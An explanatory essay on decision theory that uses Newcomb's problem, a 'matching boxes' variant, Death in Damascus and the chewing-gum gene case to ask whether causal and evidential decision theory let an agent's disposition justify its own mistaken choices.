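# Should the right choice depend on how the agent is disposed to choose? Independence principles in decision theory and mistakes that justify themselves

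## How can a disposition to choose affect what it is rational to choose?

Decision theory is the study of which available act it is rational for an agent to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. The usual answer is the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

Agents also have settled ways of choosing, which other people can often guess and which the agents themselves usually know something about. A shopkeeper who always pays when someone threatens him will attract more threats. A student who knows that she never finishes what she starts has a reason to turn down a long course. In both cases the tendency is part of the situation in which the person must choose, and a bad tendency can create the conditions in which giving in to it is the best remaining option. Independence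 principles are proposals that the option a theory counts as rational in a given problem should not depend on whether the agent was already inclined to take it.

### Problems, solutions and dispositions

A *decision problem* consists of the options open to the agent, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each pairing of an option with a state, and how the options and states are related. The last item is easy to leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He has the options, states and payoffs right, but he forgets that studying raises the probability of passing.

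A decision theory's *solution* to a problem is the option, or set of options, that the theory counts as rational. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, which argues for "self-confident" versions of the standard theories, similarly describes the job of a decision theory as specifying which of an agent's available acts are rational. Two theories can give the same problem different solutions.

An *act* is what the agent does on one occasion, and a *decision* is the agent's choice to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats the two as one because he counts anything an agent controls as a decision, and for most purposes the difference matters little. A *decision disposition* is a standing tendency to choose one option rather than another in problems of a given kind, whether or not that choice is right. The agent has it before the occasion arrives, and would have it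 even if the occasion never came.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case where this matters, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and a reliable predictor has already filled it or left it empty. It holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this.

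| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Philosophers have built a theory on each observation.

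*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks an option by how good the agent should expect things to be, supposing that it takes that option:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(Sᵢ & A)

Here the Sᵢ are the possible states, P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of a state conditional on the act A, and U is the utility of the outcome, which for simplicity can be its value in dollars. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, as Yudkowsky does. The expected utility of taking one box is then 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and that of taking both is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box.

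*Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. Its defenders have written it down in several ways, which agree in ordinary cases, and the version by the philosopher David Lewis is the handiest here:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ & A)

Each Kᵢ is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete description of which things the agent cares about depend on its present act, and how. Newcomb's problem has two. In the first, the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, and in the second, it is empty whatever the agent does. If the agent gives the first a probability of f, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × f and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × f + $1,000, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

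The formulas differ only in their probabilities. EDT's probabilities for the states change from one option to the next, while CDT uses the same probabilities for every option. But CDT's probabilities can still depend on what the agent believes about itself, which is how the problem with dispositions arises.

Newcomb's problem also shows why an act and a disposition must be evaluated separately. Many causal theorists grant that a person who sees the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor will notice it and fill the box. They still hold that the act itself is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by distinguishing conditional from nonconditional rationality. Conditional rationality takes the agent's circumstances as given, even those that result from its own earlier mistakes, such as a failure to prepare, while nonconditional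 rationality makes no allowance for such mistakes. Taking both boxes is conditionally rational, although a maximally rational agent would have prepared and taken only one.

Not everyone accepts that dispositions and acts should be assessed separately. When the forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* accused many readers of the site LessWrong of overlooking the distinction, one reply was that acts arise only from dispositions. To take both boxes, an agent would have to follow some instruction in its own make-up, and a good enough predictor would already have read that instruction. This is a fair point about whether the agent can outwit the predictor, but the disposition and the act can still be assessed separately. A habit of honesty can benefit someone over a lifetime and do them serious harm this afternoon, and they may sensibly want to know both. The philosopher Wolfgang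 Schwarz maintains the distinction even when the agent can see into both boxes. He holds that taking both is then rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, although nearly all the people who irrationally take one box become millionaires.

So far the disposition has affected only how rich the agent gets. The probability f drops out of the CDT calculation because taking two boxes yields $1,000 more at any value of f. An agent disposed to take one box and an agent disposed to take two will assign very different values to f, but CDT recommends the same choice to both. With a small change in the payoffs, it recommends different choices to them.

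### Matching boxes

Suppose the agent may take only one of two closed boxes, the left or the right. A 95% accurate predictor has already put money in the box it expected the agent to take, $10 if that was the left box or $100 if it was the right. The other box is empty.

| | Predictor expected left | Predictor expected right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | $10 | $0 |
| Take the right box | $0 | $100 |

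Let p be the agent's probability that the predictor expected right. The money is already in place, so under CDT the value of going left is 10(1 − p) and the value of going right is 100p. Going right has the higher value when 100p > 10 − 10p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%. Unlike f in Newcomb's problem, p does not cancel out of the comparison.

If an agent is sure that it is disposed to go left, then p = 0.05, because the predictor is right about such agents 95% of the time. Going left is worth $10 × 0.95 = $9.50 and going right is worth $100 × 0.05 = $5, so according to CDT the agent should go left. If the agent is instead sure that it is disposed to go right, then p = 0.95. Going right is now worth $95 and going left is worth $0.50, so according to CDT it should go right.

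Both agents face the same boxes, care equally about money, and apply the same formula without error. Yet they arrive at opposite solutions, and the one who goes left expects a tenth as much money as the other.

Going left in this case is a *self-justifying mistake*, meaning a choice that a theory endorses only because the agent was disposed to make it, and would reject for an agent disposed otherwise. CDT also endorses going right only for some agents, but they don't have to be disposed to go right. They only need to lack a disposition to go left. Let q be the agent's probability that it will itself go right. Then p = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q, and p exceeds 1/11 whenever q exceeds 1/22. An agent with no idea what it will do has q = 0.5, values the boxes at $5 and $50, and goes right. An agent has a reason to go left only if it is more than about 95% sure that it will, which requires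 a disposition to go left or at least a firm belief that it has one.

Calling the choice a "mistake" is contentious. A defender of CDT could answer that the agent who goes left acts perfectly well, since the money is very probably on the left and going right would cost $4.50 in expectation. On this view the fault lies in the agent's disposition, which it cannot now change. Causal theorists defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem in the same way, but the defence is weaker here. Taking both boxes brings in another $1,000 for any agent, whatever its disposition. The agent who goes left has no such reason, and would have to say that left is best for it because it is the sort of agent that goes left.

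An error can also persist by corrupting the agent's standards, which is a different failing. Yudkowsky imagines Abby, whose brain has a bug that makes her pick the alphabetically first option whenever she faces exactly four. She will then take an eight percent chance of $100 over a ninety percent chance of $10,000 and think it the only sensible choice. Asked to choose among four ways of making decisions, she may pick her present one for the same alphabetical reason, and so keep the flaw even after reflecting on it. An outsider could still help Abby by offering her two or five ways of deciding instead. The agent in matching boxes has no such bug in its method. It weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as CDT requires, and it is right about the probabilities.

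### Through the world and through self-knowledge

In matching boxes, the agent's disposition leads the predictor to put the money in one place rather than the other, and it also gives the agent evidence about where the money is. Either effect can occur without the other.

A disposition can change an agent's circumstances as long as someone or something responds to it. Yudkowsky's preferred illustration is a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A stranded man promises a passing driver a reward for taking him home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what will be worse for him, so he would not pay once he was safe. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert. The man's disposition has changed his circumstances before he can act on it, even though the driver only wants to be paid and is not trying to punish irrationality. Yudkowsky calls a problem *decision-determined* if the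 outcome depends on the agent only through the sort of decision it makes. Parfit's case fits this definition only roughly, since the outcome also depends on how readily the man blushes, but Yudkowsky thinks even a faint dependence on the sort of decision an agent makes is enough to matter.

Making the matching boxes out of glass isolates this route. An agent disposed to go left will usually see $10 on the left and nothing on the right. When it does, it should go left, and it can work out why without any beliefs about its own disposition.

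The other way a disposition can affect what it is rational to choose is through the agent's beliefs about itself. The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, gives a clear example in a passage Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes the sure $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem, and Irene, who refused it and is now rich, asks her why. Rachel starts from the premise "I know that I am the type who takes the money". The predictor knew this too, so she had good reason to think that the million was never there.

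In the original problem, Rachel could leave out that premise and still take the money, but Yudkowsky adds an option that makes the premise necessary. Suppose the opaque box has been full on 63 of the last 100 occasions, and a third button takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet, at 5-for-1, that the opaque box is full. An agent who reasons from the record alone gives the box a 63% chance of being full and values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so it presses the third button. An agent who knows that it takes both boxes, and that the predictor foresaw this, expects to lose the $100. Causal decision theorists who want to do well here must therefore let the agent use what it knows about its own choice, but in matching boxes, using that knowledge leads the agent to the left box.

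Some philosophers would reject this second route. Isaac Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still making up its mind has no degrees of belief about what it will do. Joyce disagrees. He holds that a deliberating agent may assign probabilities to its own acts, even if bets are a poor way to measure them because a bet on one's own act can change how likely the act is. Levi's ban is also hard to maintain in matching boxes. The prediction is a past event, and an agent can surely have some view about it. If the agent gives probability p to the predictor having predicted a particular act, and accepts that the predictor is 95% accurate whichever act the agent chooses, then it is committed to a probability q for that act, where p = 0.05 + 0.9q.

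Facts about an agent can properly change what the agent should do. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people must choose between two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. People who know they have the first genotype should choose A, and people who know they have the second should choose B, so it would be silly to demand a single answer for both groups. An agent disposed to go left could claim that it is sensibly adjusting to its disposition in the same way. But the disposition, unlike a genotype, is a tendency to give one particular answer to the problem, and under CDT it also helps determine whether that answer is correct.

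## Can expecting to make a choice make it the right one?

In matching boxes, CDT's recommendation depends on whether the agent's credence in going right is above or below 1/22. Agents base such *act credences* (the probabilities they give to taking each of their own options) mostly on knowledge of their own dispositions. CDT therefore violates the *independence requirement*, under which a problem's solution must not vary with the agent's disposition.

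What a person ought to do can depend on what they believe, and hardly anyone objects to this. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) imagine a hungry party guest looking at hors d'oeuvres that seem delicious but, unknown to the guest, carry a lethal strain of botulism. In one sense of "ought", the guest ought to eat them, although the consequences will be disastrous. Hare and Hedden are concerned with a more controversial kind of dependence, in which what a person ought to do at a certain time depends on what they believe they will do at that time. They call it Decision Dependence.

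Matching boxes is a self-reinforcing problem, because an option looks better the more confident the agent is of taking it. In a self-frustrating problem, greater confidence makes the option look worse. Causal theorists have mostly worried about self-frustrating problems and designed several of their remedies for them. Those remedies work much less well in matching boxes.

### Choices that hold up once made

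One remedy is to add a test that every rational choice must pass. Richard Jeffrey, an evidential decision theorist, proposed such a test in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. He called an option *ratifiable* if no alternative beats it in expected utility once the agent supposes that it has decided on that option. Write EU_A(B) for the expected utility of doing B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if it had decided on A. Then A is ratifiable if and only if

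EU_A(A) ≥ EU_A(B) for every alternative B.

In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept, since an agent that has settled on a ratifiable option has no reason to switch. Jeffrey wanted a theory that avoided causal notions, but causal theorists can also test options for ratifiability, using their own expected utilities.

For matching boxes, the test uses the same expected utilities as before:

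| | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing the agent has decided on left | $9.50 | $5.00 |
| Supposing the agent has decided on right | $0.50 | $95.00 |

Left beats right in the top row, and right beats left in the bottom row, so both options are ratifiable. Skyrms opens his paper with the ancient philosopher Arcesilaus's saying that a right action is one that has a probable justification once someone has performed it. By that standard, an agent that goes left acts rightly, because it can point out afterwards that the money was very probably on the left.

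Going left is ratifiable only because the predictor is so accurate. If the predictor were right 90% of the time, an agent that had decided on left would value left at $9 and right at $10, so it would have a reason to switch. The break-even accuracy is 10/11, or about 91%. With a 95% accurate predictor, left stops being ratifiable once the right-hand prize exceeds $190, because a 5% chance of that much is worth more than a 95% chance of $10. But if the predictor never errs, left is ratifiable however large the right-hand prize is, because an agent sure of going left would also be sure that the right box is empty.

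### Choices that undermine themselves

The standard self-frustrating problem is Death in Damascus, from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A traveller must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city the traveller will choose and is waiting there. The traveller will die if they meet and live if they do not.

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, uses a lopsided version in which Death tends to guess Damascus. If the traveller goes to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that Death is there. If the traveller goes to Aleppo, there is only a 60% chance that Death is there. Let living be worth 10 and dying 0, and let a be the traveller's credence in going to Aleppo. Under CDT,

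EU(Aleppo) = 9 − 5a

EU(Damascus) = 1 + 5a.

Damascus is better when a is above 4/5, and Aleppo is better when it is below. A traveller who decides on either city therefore has a reason to prefer the other, so neither option is ratifiable.

If rationality requires ratifiability, this traveller can't do anything rational. Gibbard and Harper thought the instability came from the oddity of such cases, not from a fault in CDT. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, remarks that this is little help to people who want to know what to do. A causal theorist could drop the ratifiability requirement whenever no option meets it, but then every option becomes permissible, including some that look plainly foolish.

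In the philosopher Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case, someone would like to rid the world of psychopaths and can press a button that kills all of them. They would much rather stay alive, however, and are virtually certain that only a psychopath would press it. Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* assigns pressing a value of +10 if one is not a psychopath and −90 if one is, and assigns leaving the button alone a value of 0. Supposing that one has decided to press, pressing is worth −90, which is worse than leaving the button alone, so pressing is not ratifiable. Supposing that one has decided not to press, pressing is worth +10, so leaving the button alone is not ratifiable either. Wedgwood nevertheless thinks that leaving it alone is clearly the rational choice, and this is hard to dispute.

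So a choice can apparently be rational without being ratifiable. Matching boxes raises the question of whether a ratifiable choice can still be a mistake. The test depends only on how each option looks to someone who has already chosen it, and going left looks fine to someone who has chosen to go left.

Gallow has a further objection to CDT's advice in Death in Damascus, and it bears on matching boxes. The advice changes when the traveller learns that they have decided to follow it, even though they could have worked out beforehand that deciding on Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there. Gallow thinks a theory of choice should take such foreseeable information into account before it recommends anything.

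### Deliberation as a process

Several causal theorists, including Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, have tried to take that information into account by treating deliberation as a process. In outline, the agent starts with credences about what it will do and uses them to calculate the expected utility of each option. It then raises its credence that it will choose the option with the higher expected utility. Since its own acts are evidence about the prediction, this changes its probabilities for the states of the world, so it calculates again. It stops when the calculation gives it no reason to shift its credences further.

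In Death in Damascus, a traveller who is nearly sure of going to Aleppo finds that Damascus is better and becomes less sure. One who is nearly sure of going to Damascus finds that Aleppo is better and shifts the other way. If the steps in this process are small enough, both travellers' credence in going to Aleppo ends up at about 4/5, at which both cities have an expected utility of 5. The traveller's initial disposition makes no difference to where deliberation ends, so the process meets the independence requirement in this case.

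In matching boxes, the same process makes initial differences larger. Let q again be the agent's credence in going right, so that the probability that the money is on the right is p = 0.05 + 0.9q. Then

EU(left) = 10(1 − p) = 9.5 − 9q

EU(right) = 100p = 5 + 90q.

Going right is better whenever 99q exceeds 4.5, so the dividing line is again 1/22, or about 4.5%. Suppose the agent moves its credence a tenth of the way towards certainty in the better option in each round. Any rule that moves towards the better option would give the same final result. The table shows two agents that start with credences of 5% and 4% in going right.

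| | Agent starting at 5%: q | Left / right | Agent starting at 4%: q | Left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | $9.05 / $9.50 | 4.0% | $9.14 / $8.60 |
| After one round | 14.5% | $8.20 / $18.05 | 3.6% | $9.18 / $8.24 |
| After two rounds | 23.1% | $7.43 / $25.75 | 3.2% | $9.21 / $7.92 |

The agents begin one percentage point apart and nearly agree about what the boxes are worth. One becomes certain of going right and expects $95, while the other becomes certain of going left and expects $9.50. An agent that starts at exactly 1/22 is indifferent and stays there, but the slightest change in that probability will lead it to become certain of going one way or the other.

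A causal theorist could take some comfort from how small the bad region is, since over 95% of possible starting points lead to the right box. But an agent who has a firm habit of going left, and knows it, starts inside the bad region. Deliberating longer and more carefully only strengthens that agent's habit.

The region also grows if the agent dislikes risk. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells object that CDT wrongly recommends a risky option in self-frustrating problems that include a safe one. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) replies that CDT does so only if the agent is neutral about risk, and that a risk-averse version of CDT can recommend the safe option. But in matching boxes, risk aversion makes things worse. To an agent that expects to go left, the $100 is unlikely and the $10 is nearly certain. If the agent weights each prize by the square of its probability,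 for instance, the dividing line rises from about 4.5% to about 21%, and many more agents end up going left.

The process may not work even in Death in Damascus, because it ends with a credence of 4/5 in going to Aleppo and the traveller still has to go somewhere. *Tournament Decision Theory*, which defends a rival account, asks whether the deliberational view has replaced a practical question (where should I go?) with a question about belief (how confident should I be that I will go there?). Joyce can answer by adopting the philosopher David Velleman's idea that deciding is forming a certain kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do, but *Tournament Decision Theory* notes that this is a substantial extra commitment.

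Arntzenius speaks instead of a *mixed decision*, a probability distribution over acts, which is like tossing a biased coin in one's head. Plommer finds an error in how Arntzenius values these decisions, and explains it with a story about pets. An animal shelter will deliver two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are the same species and equally likely to be cats or dogs. A gambler agrees to bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. The gambler is certain to lose, even though either bet would be fair by itself and the average of the two therefore looks fair as well.

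A mixed decision goes wrong in the same way if Death can foresee how the mental coin will land. When the traveller has a credence of 4/5 in going to Aleppo, CDT gives each city a 50% chance of survival. But the traveller actually survives only 40% of the time in Aleppo and 10% in Damascus, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%. Plommer tentatively accepts a proposal by Joyce that leads to a similar process of deliberation for a different reason.

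### Deliberating without predicting oneself

If act credences cause the trouble, perhaps Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are right that a deliberating agent has none. *Tournament Decision Theory* collects their reasons and some from other philosophers. Spohn thinks act credences erase the distinction between acts and states, on which decision theory relies. Levi thinks an agent cannot assign them and still regard itself as free. Both also argue that act credences do not fit the usual link between probabilities and betting rates. Huw Price adds that an agent cannot have enough evidence to form one while deliberating.

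The proposal draws on the common-sense distinction between predicting and deciding. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, points out that predicting one will lose a match is different from deciding to throw it, even though one's view of the future is much the same either way. The CDT calculation for matching boxes leaves out this difference. q may be low because the agent has decided to go left, or because it has watched itself go left many times and expects to do so again. If agents could not use predictions about themselves while deliberating, an old habit would at least not count as a reason to continue it.

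But CDT still needs a value for p, the probability that the money is on the right. It doesn't need such a probability in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was. In matching boxes, the advantage of going right over going left is 99q − 4.5 dollars, which ranges from −$4.50 when q is 0 to $94.50 when q is 1. An agent that may not assign q cannot tell whether this figure is positive or negative. The ban is therefore harmless in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's disposition made no difference anyway, but it leaves CDT without an answer in matching boxes, where the disposition did matter.

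The agent could try to get p from another source, such as the predictor's record with earlier players. If half of them went right, the right box held the money half the time, and the agent should go right, whatever the agent's own disposition. But if 99% of them went left, the right box held the money in only about 6% of cases, which is below the 1/11 that would make it worth choosing. A newcomer with no settled disposition should then go left because other people did. The mistake now justifies itself across a population, since each new player who goes left adds to the record that justifies going left.

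Taking p from the record does not avoid act credences either. Since p and q are tied together, an agent that puts p at 5.9% is committed to a 1% credence in going right. It has in effect assumed that it will behave like everyone else.

Joyce, who rejects the ban, agrees with part of the motivation for it. In a passage Gallow quotes, he says that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do, and may readjust its act credences "at will". He has a good reason for this, which is that beliefs about one's own present choice are self-fulfilling. An agent that decides to do something unusual creates excellent evidence that it will do it. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives the example of someone in Death in Damascus who knows that they are lazy and will probably not leave Aleppo. They should not treat their laziness as a reason to go to Damascus, since they can create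 conclusive evidence that they are going just by deciding to go.

This is an improvement for an agent with a habit of going left, because the habit no longer fixes the value of q at which deliberation must begin. The agent can begin higher, but it can also begin at zero, in which case the calculation will endorse going left. Nothing Joyce says about act credences gives the agent a reason to begin anywhere else, so the freedom he allows doesn't settle which box to take.

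### Could both choices be rational?

A causal theorist may see no problem here. On this view, it is rational for an agent who believes the money is on the left to go left, and for an agent who believes it is on the right to go right, and each belief is well founded. Similarly, if two people have seen different weather forecasts, neither makes a mistake when one takes an umbrella and the other does not. Any fault in the agent's disposition is a separate matter, as it was in Newcomb's problem.

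Some defenders of CDT even regard this sort of dependence as useful. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco uses decision dependence to respond to a dilemma that the philosopher Adam Elga posed for CDT in a deterministic world. Fusco argues that this dependence arises naturally from CDT's own formula together with Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for revising one's probabilities when new evidence falls short of certainty. If that is right, causal theorists cannot simply remove decision dependence as though it were an addition to their theory.

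The comparison with weather forecasts is weaker than it looks, though. Gallow discusses a close relative of matching boxes called Cake in Damascus, in which a fairy godmother has left cake in the city where she predicted the traveller would go. A traveller who goes to Damascus has a 90% chance of finding cake, and one who goes to Aleppo has a 60% chance. CDT recommends Aleppo only to a traveller who is already more than 80% confident of going there. Gallow grants that such confidence is sometimes evidence about where the cake is, much as a forecast is evidence about rain, but denies that it always is.

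Suppose a traveller who follows EDT begins with a high credence in going to Aleppo. EDT recommends Damascus, where the traveller is more likely to find cake, so they will go there whatever their initial credence was. That credence therefore carries no information about the prediction or where the cake is, yet CDT counts the choice of Damascus as irrational because of it. A causal theorist could reply that the traveller should have had a more accurate credence. This is fair, but it makes CDT's verdict depend on a further rule about what agents should believe about themselves.

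Gallow's other argument concerns changes of mind, and it carries over directly to matching boxes. An agent that is sure it will go left can still form the intention to go right, which would raise its credence in going right almost to certainty. No rule of good reasoning about evidence forbids this. Once the agent has this intention, CDT recommends going right. Since each step is permitted when the agent takes it, it seems that the agent may now do both in turn. Yet before the change of mind, CDT requires the agent to go left.

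A causal theorist can reject the principle behind this argument, because an act that would be irrational now can become rational when new evidence arrives. For example, someone who has not yet seen the forecast should not plan to leave their umbrella at home whatever the forecast says, even if leaving it would be right after a good forecast. But that person does not know what the forecast will say, whereas the agent in matching boxes already knows what evidence it would have after deciding to go right, and that it would then expect to receive $95. Gallow's complaint about foreseeable information therefore applies here too.

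The causal theorist can strengthen this defence by no longer tying the solution to the agent's current beliefs, and saying instead that both boxes are permissible for every agent because both are ratifiable. The solution to matching boxes is then the set containing left and right, whichever way the agent is disposed to go. This satisfies the independence requirement as stated. Going left is also no longer a self-justifying mistake in the strict sense, since the theory would permit it whatever the agent's disposition.

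I think most people would find this a disappointing way to satisfy the requirement, because it treats an option that leads the agent to expect $9.50 as no worse than one that leads it to expect $95. But causal theorists have a serious reply. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem also expect more money than people who take both, and causal theorists have always denied that this makes taking one box rational. To say that right is better than left, they need a reason that doesn't also justify leaving $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem.

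### Ranking choices that both hold up

Gallow offers such a reason. He separates the good the world has already provided from the good the agent's act would add. He thinks an agent should ignore any news its choice brings about the first but pay attention to news about the second.

For a choice between two options A and B, Gallow asks how much better A would do than B, on the supposition that the agent chooses A. In the notation used above, this is

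I(A over B) = EU_A(A) − EU_A(B).

The agent then calculates how much better B would do than A, supposing it chooses B, and prefers the option with the larger figure. In matching boxes, an agent that goes right expects to do $95 − $0.50 = $94.50 better than if it had gone left. An agent that goes left expects to do $9.50 − $5 = $4.50 better than if it had gone right. Each option is better than the other if the agent chooses it, but the advantage of going right is $90 larger, so the agent should go right.

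In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better than taking one, whichever the agent chooses, so Gallow's rule recommends taking both, as CDT does. EDT also recommends going right in matching boxes, but it does so by comparing $95 with $9.50, and the same kind of comparison leads it to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Gallow's calculation uses only probabilities conditional on each choice, not the agent's credence about what it will do. This makes the rule attractive to anyone who agrees with Spohn and Levi. On some accounts of conditional probability, however, an agent cannot have a probability conditional on an act without also having a probability for the act itself.

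Other philosophers have reached the same verdict by related routes. Gallow reports that David James Barnett agrees with him about every choice between two options. Wedgwood compares an option with a benchmark within each state, ignores how good the states are relative to each other, and weights the results by the states' probabilities conditional on choosing that option. If the benchmark is the average of the payoffs available in the state, his theory agrees with Barnett's for two options. When the predictor expected left, the average payoff is $5, so going left is $5 above it and going right is $5 below. When the predictor expected right, the average is $50, so going right is $50 above it and going left is $50 below. Going right then scores 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 5 = 47.25, and going left scores 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.25.

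*Tournament Decision Theory* also compares options in pairs and picks the winner based on the results of all the pairings. The theory is meant to keep CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem without requiring agents to use their initial act credences when they deliberate.

Comparing options in pairs becomes harder when there are more than two. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent must choose one of three boxes, P, Q and R. A predictor that is right 80% of the time has put $50 in R if it expected P, $100 in Q if it expected R, or $150 in P if it expected Q. The pairwise comparisons favour P over Q by 115, Q over R by 80, and R over P by 15. Barnett accepts this circle of preferences. Gallow thinks circular preferences are irrational, so he keeps the strongest comparisons and discards any weaker one that would complete a circle, a procedure he borrowed from a method for counting votes. Here he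 discards the preference for R over P, so the agent should rank P above Q and Q above R. Gallow admits that in some unusual cases his theory recommends an option that does worse than some alternative in every possible state of the world. Causal theorists who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because doing so pays more in every state may find that hard to accept.

Gallow's answer in matching boxes also depends on the agent's choice being evidence about the prediction. Suppose that the predictor examines only the agent's disposition, and that the agent already knows it is disposed to go left. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about where the money is, so the probability that the money is on the right stays at 5% whichever box it takes. Whether the agent supposes that it goes left or right, going left would be $4.50 better, so it should go left according to Gallow's rule. For an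 agent that knows it is disposed to go right, the probability that the money is on the right would stay at 95%, and by the same rule it should go right.

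## Does treating a choice as evidence avoid the problem?

EDT seems to offer a way out, because it does not ask the agent how likely it is to take each option. To value going right in matching boxes, an agent that follows EDT supposes that it goes right and asks how likely it then is that the predictor expected this. Writing V for expected utility as EDT calculates it,

V(right) = 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $0 = $95

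V(left) = 0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $0 = $9.50.

Neither line contains q, the agent's credence that it will go right. An agent that is 90% sure of going right and one that is 1% sure get the same two figures, so EDT recommends the right box to both. (An agent with q = 0 is a harder case, since it would have to condition on something it is certain will not happen.) EDT therefore appears to meet the independence requirement while recommending the option that earns more money.

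This relies on the 95% figure still being correct after the agent accounts for everything else it knows, and for some agents it isn't.

### When the agent knows what the predictor saw

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts a Newcomb problem as genuine only if nothing the agent knows while deliberating changes its probability that the prediction is correct, given the option it takes. Neal uses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger to show how easily a story can break this condition. An oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants on a game show and predicts how many boxes each will take. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the only thing Cassandra asked her was whether she was one. If the student knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes, she can work out that her opaque box is empty before she decides. Taking one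 box would give her no new evidence about its contents, so under EDT she should take both.

The student's answer to Cassandra *screens off* her choice from the contents of the box. Once she knows that answer, which is what Cassandra relied on, the student's choice is no longer statistically connected to the contents.

The same thing can happen in the version of matching boxes that caused trouble for Gallow's rule, where the predictor examines only the agent's disposition. EDT's values then depend on what the agent knows about that disposition:

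| | V(left) | V(right) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has no idea how it is disposed | $9.50 | $95 |
| Agent knows it is disposed to go left | $9.50 | $5 |
| Agent knows it is disposed to go right | $0.50 | $95 |

The last two rows match CDT's figures for an agent that has decided on left or on right. EDT therefore recommends left to one agent and right to the other, and going left is a self-justifying mistake under EDT as well.

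EDT goes wrong only at a higher level of confidence, though. CDT recommends left to any agent that is more than about 95% sure of going left. Suppose that agents act against their dispositions one time in a hundred, at random, and that an agent is 99% sure it is disposed to go left. If it goes right, either it was disposed to go right or it was disposed to go left and slipped. These are equally likely (0.01 × 0.99 in each case), so the agent gives a 50% probability to the predictor having expected right. It therefore values going right at $50 and goes right. EDT would tell it to go left only if it were about 99.95% sure that it was disposed to go left.

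Vaguer self-knowledge does even less harm. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right about 70% of people, but the agent knows that it belongs to an unusual fifth of the population. It should then think the prediction has only a 56% chance of being correct, whichever option it takes. If the predictor in matching boxes were that accurate, going right would be worth $56 and going left $5.60. EDT goes wrong only if the agent knows almost exactly what the predictor saw. That condition is hard to meet, but an agent with a firm habit and a clear view of itself would meet it, and it is odd that seeing itself more clearly should cost the agent $85.50.

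### The chewing-gum gene

Evidential theorists have mostly welcomed screening off because they need it to answer the best-known objection to their theory, which concerns acts that are a symptom of something bad but don't cause it. These cases are called Solomon's problem, after a story by Gibbard and Harper. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Sending for her would not provoke a revolt, but it would be a sign that he lacks charisma, and uncharismatic kings are often overthrown. Many philosophers prefer a version in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses that version as its running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial. Yudkowsky avoids it because smoking really does cause cancer, which readers may find hard to ignore.

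In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself helps to prevent abscesses. The death rates are:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Without the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk for both groups. But people who chew mostly have the gene, so an agent that does not know whether it has the gene will regard its own chewing as bad news. Suppose that 90% of chewers have the gene and 10% of abstainers do. Then

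P(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 80.9%

P(death | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 19.8%.

EDT recommends abstaining, although abstaining makes death more likely whether or not the agent has the gene. *Egan and Agents* quotes David Lewis, who compares this to an ostrich's "useless policy of managing the news".

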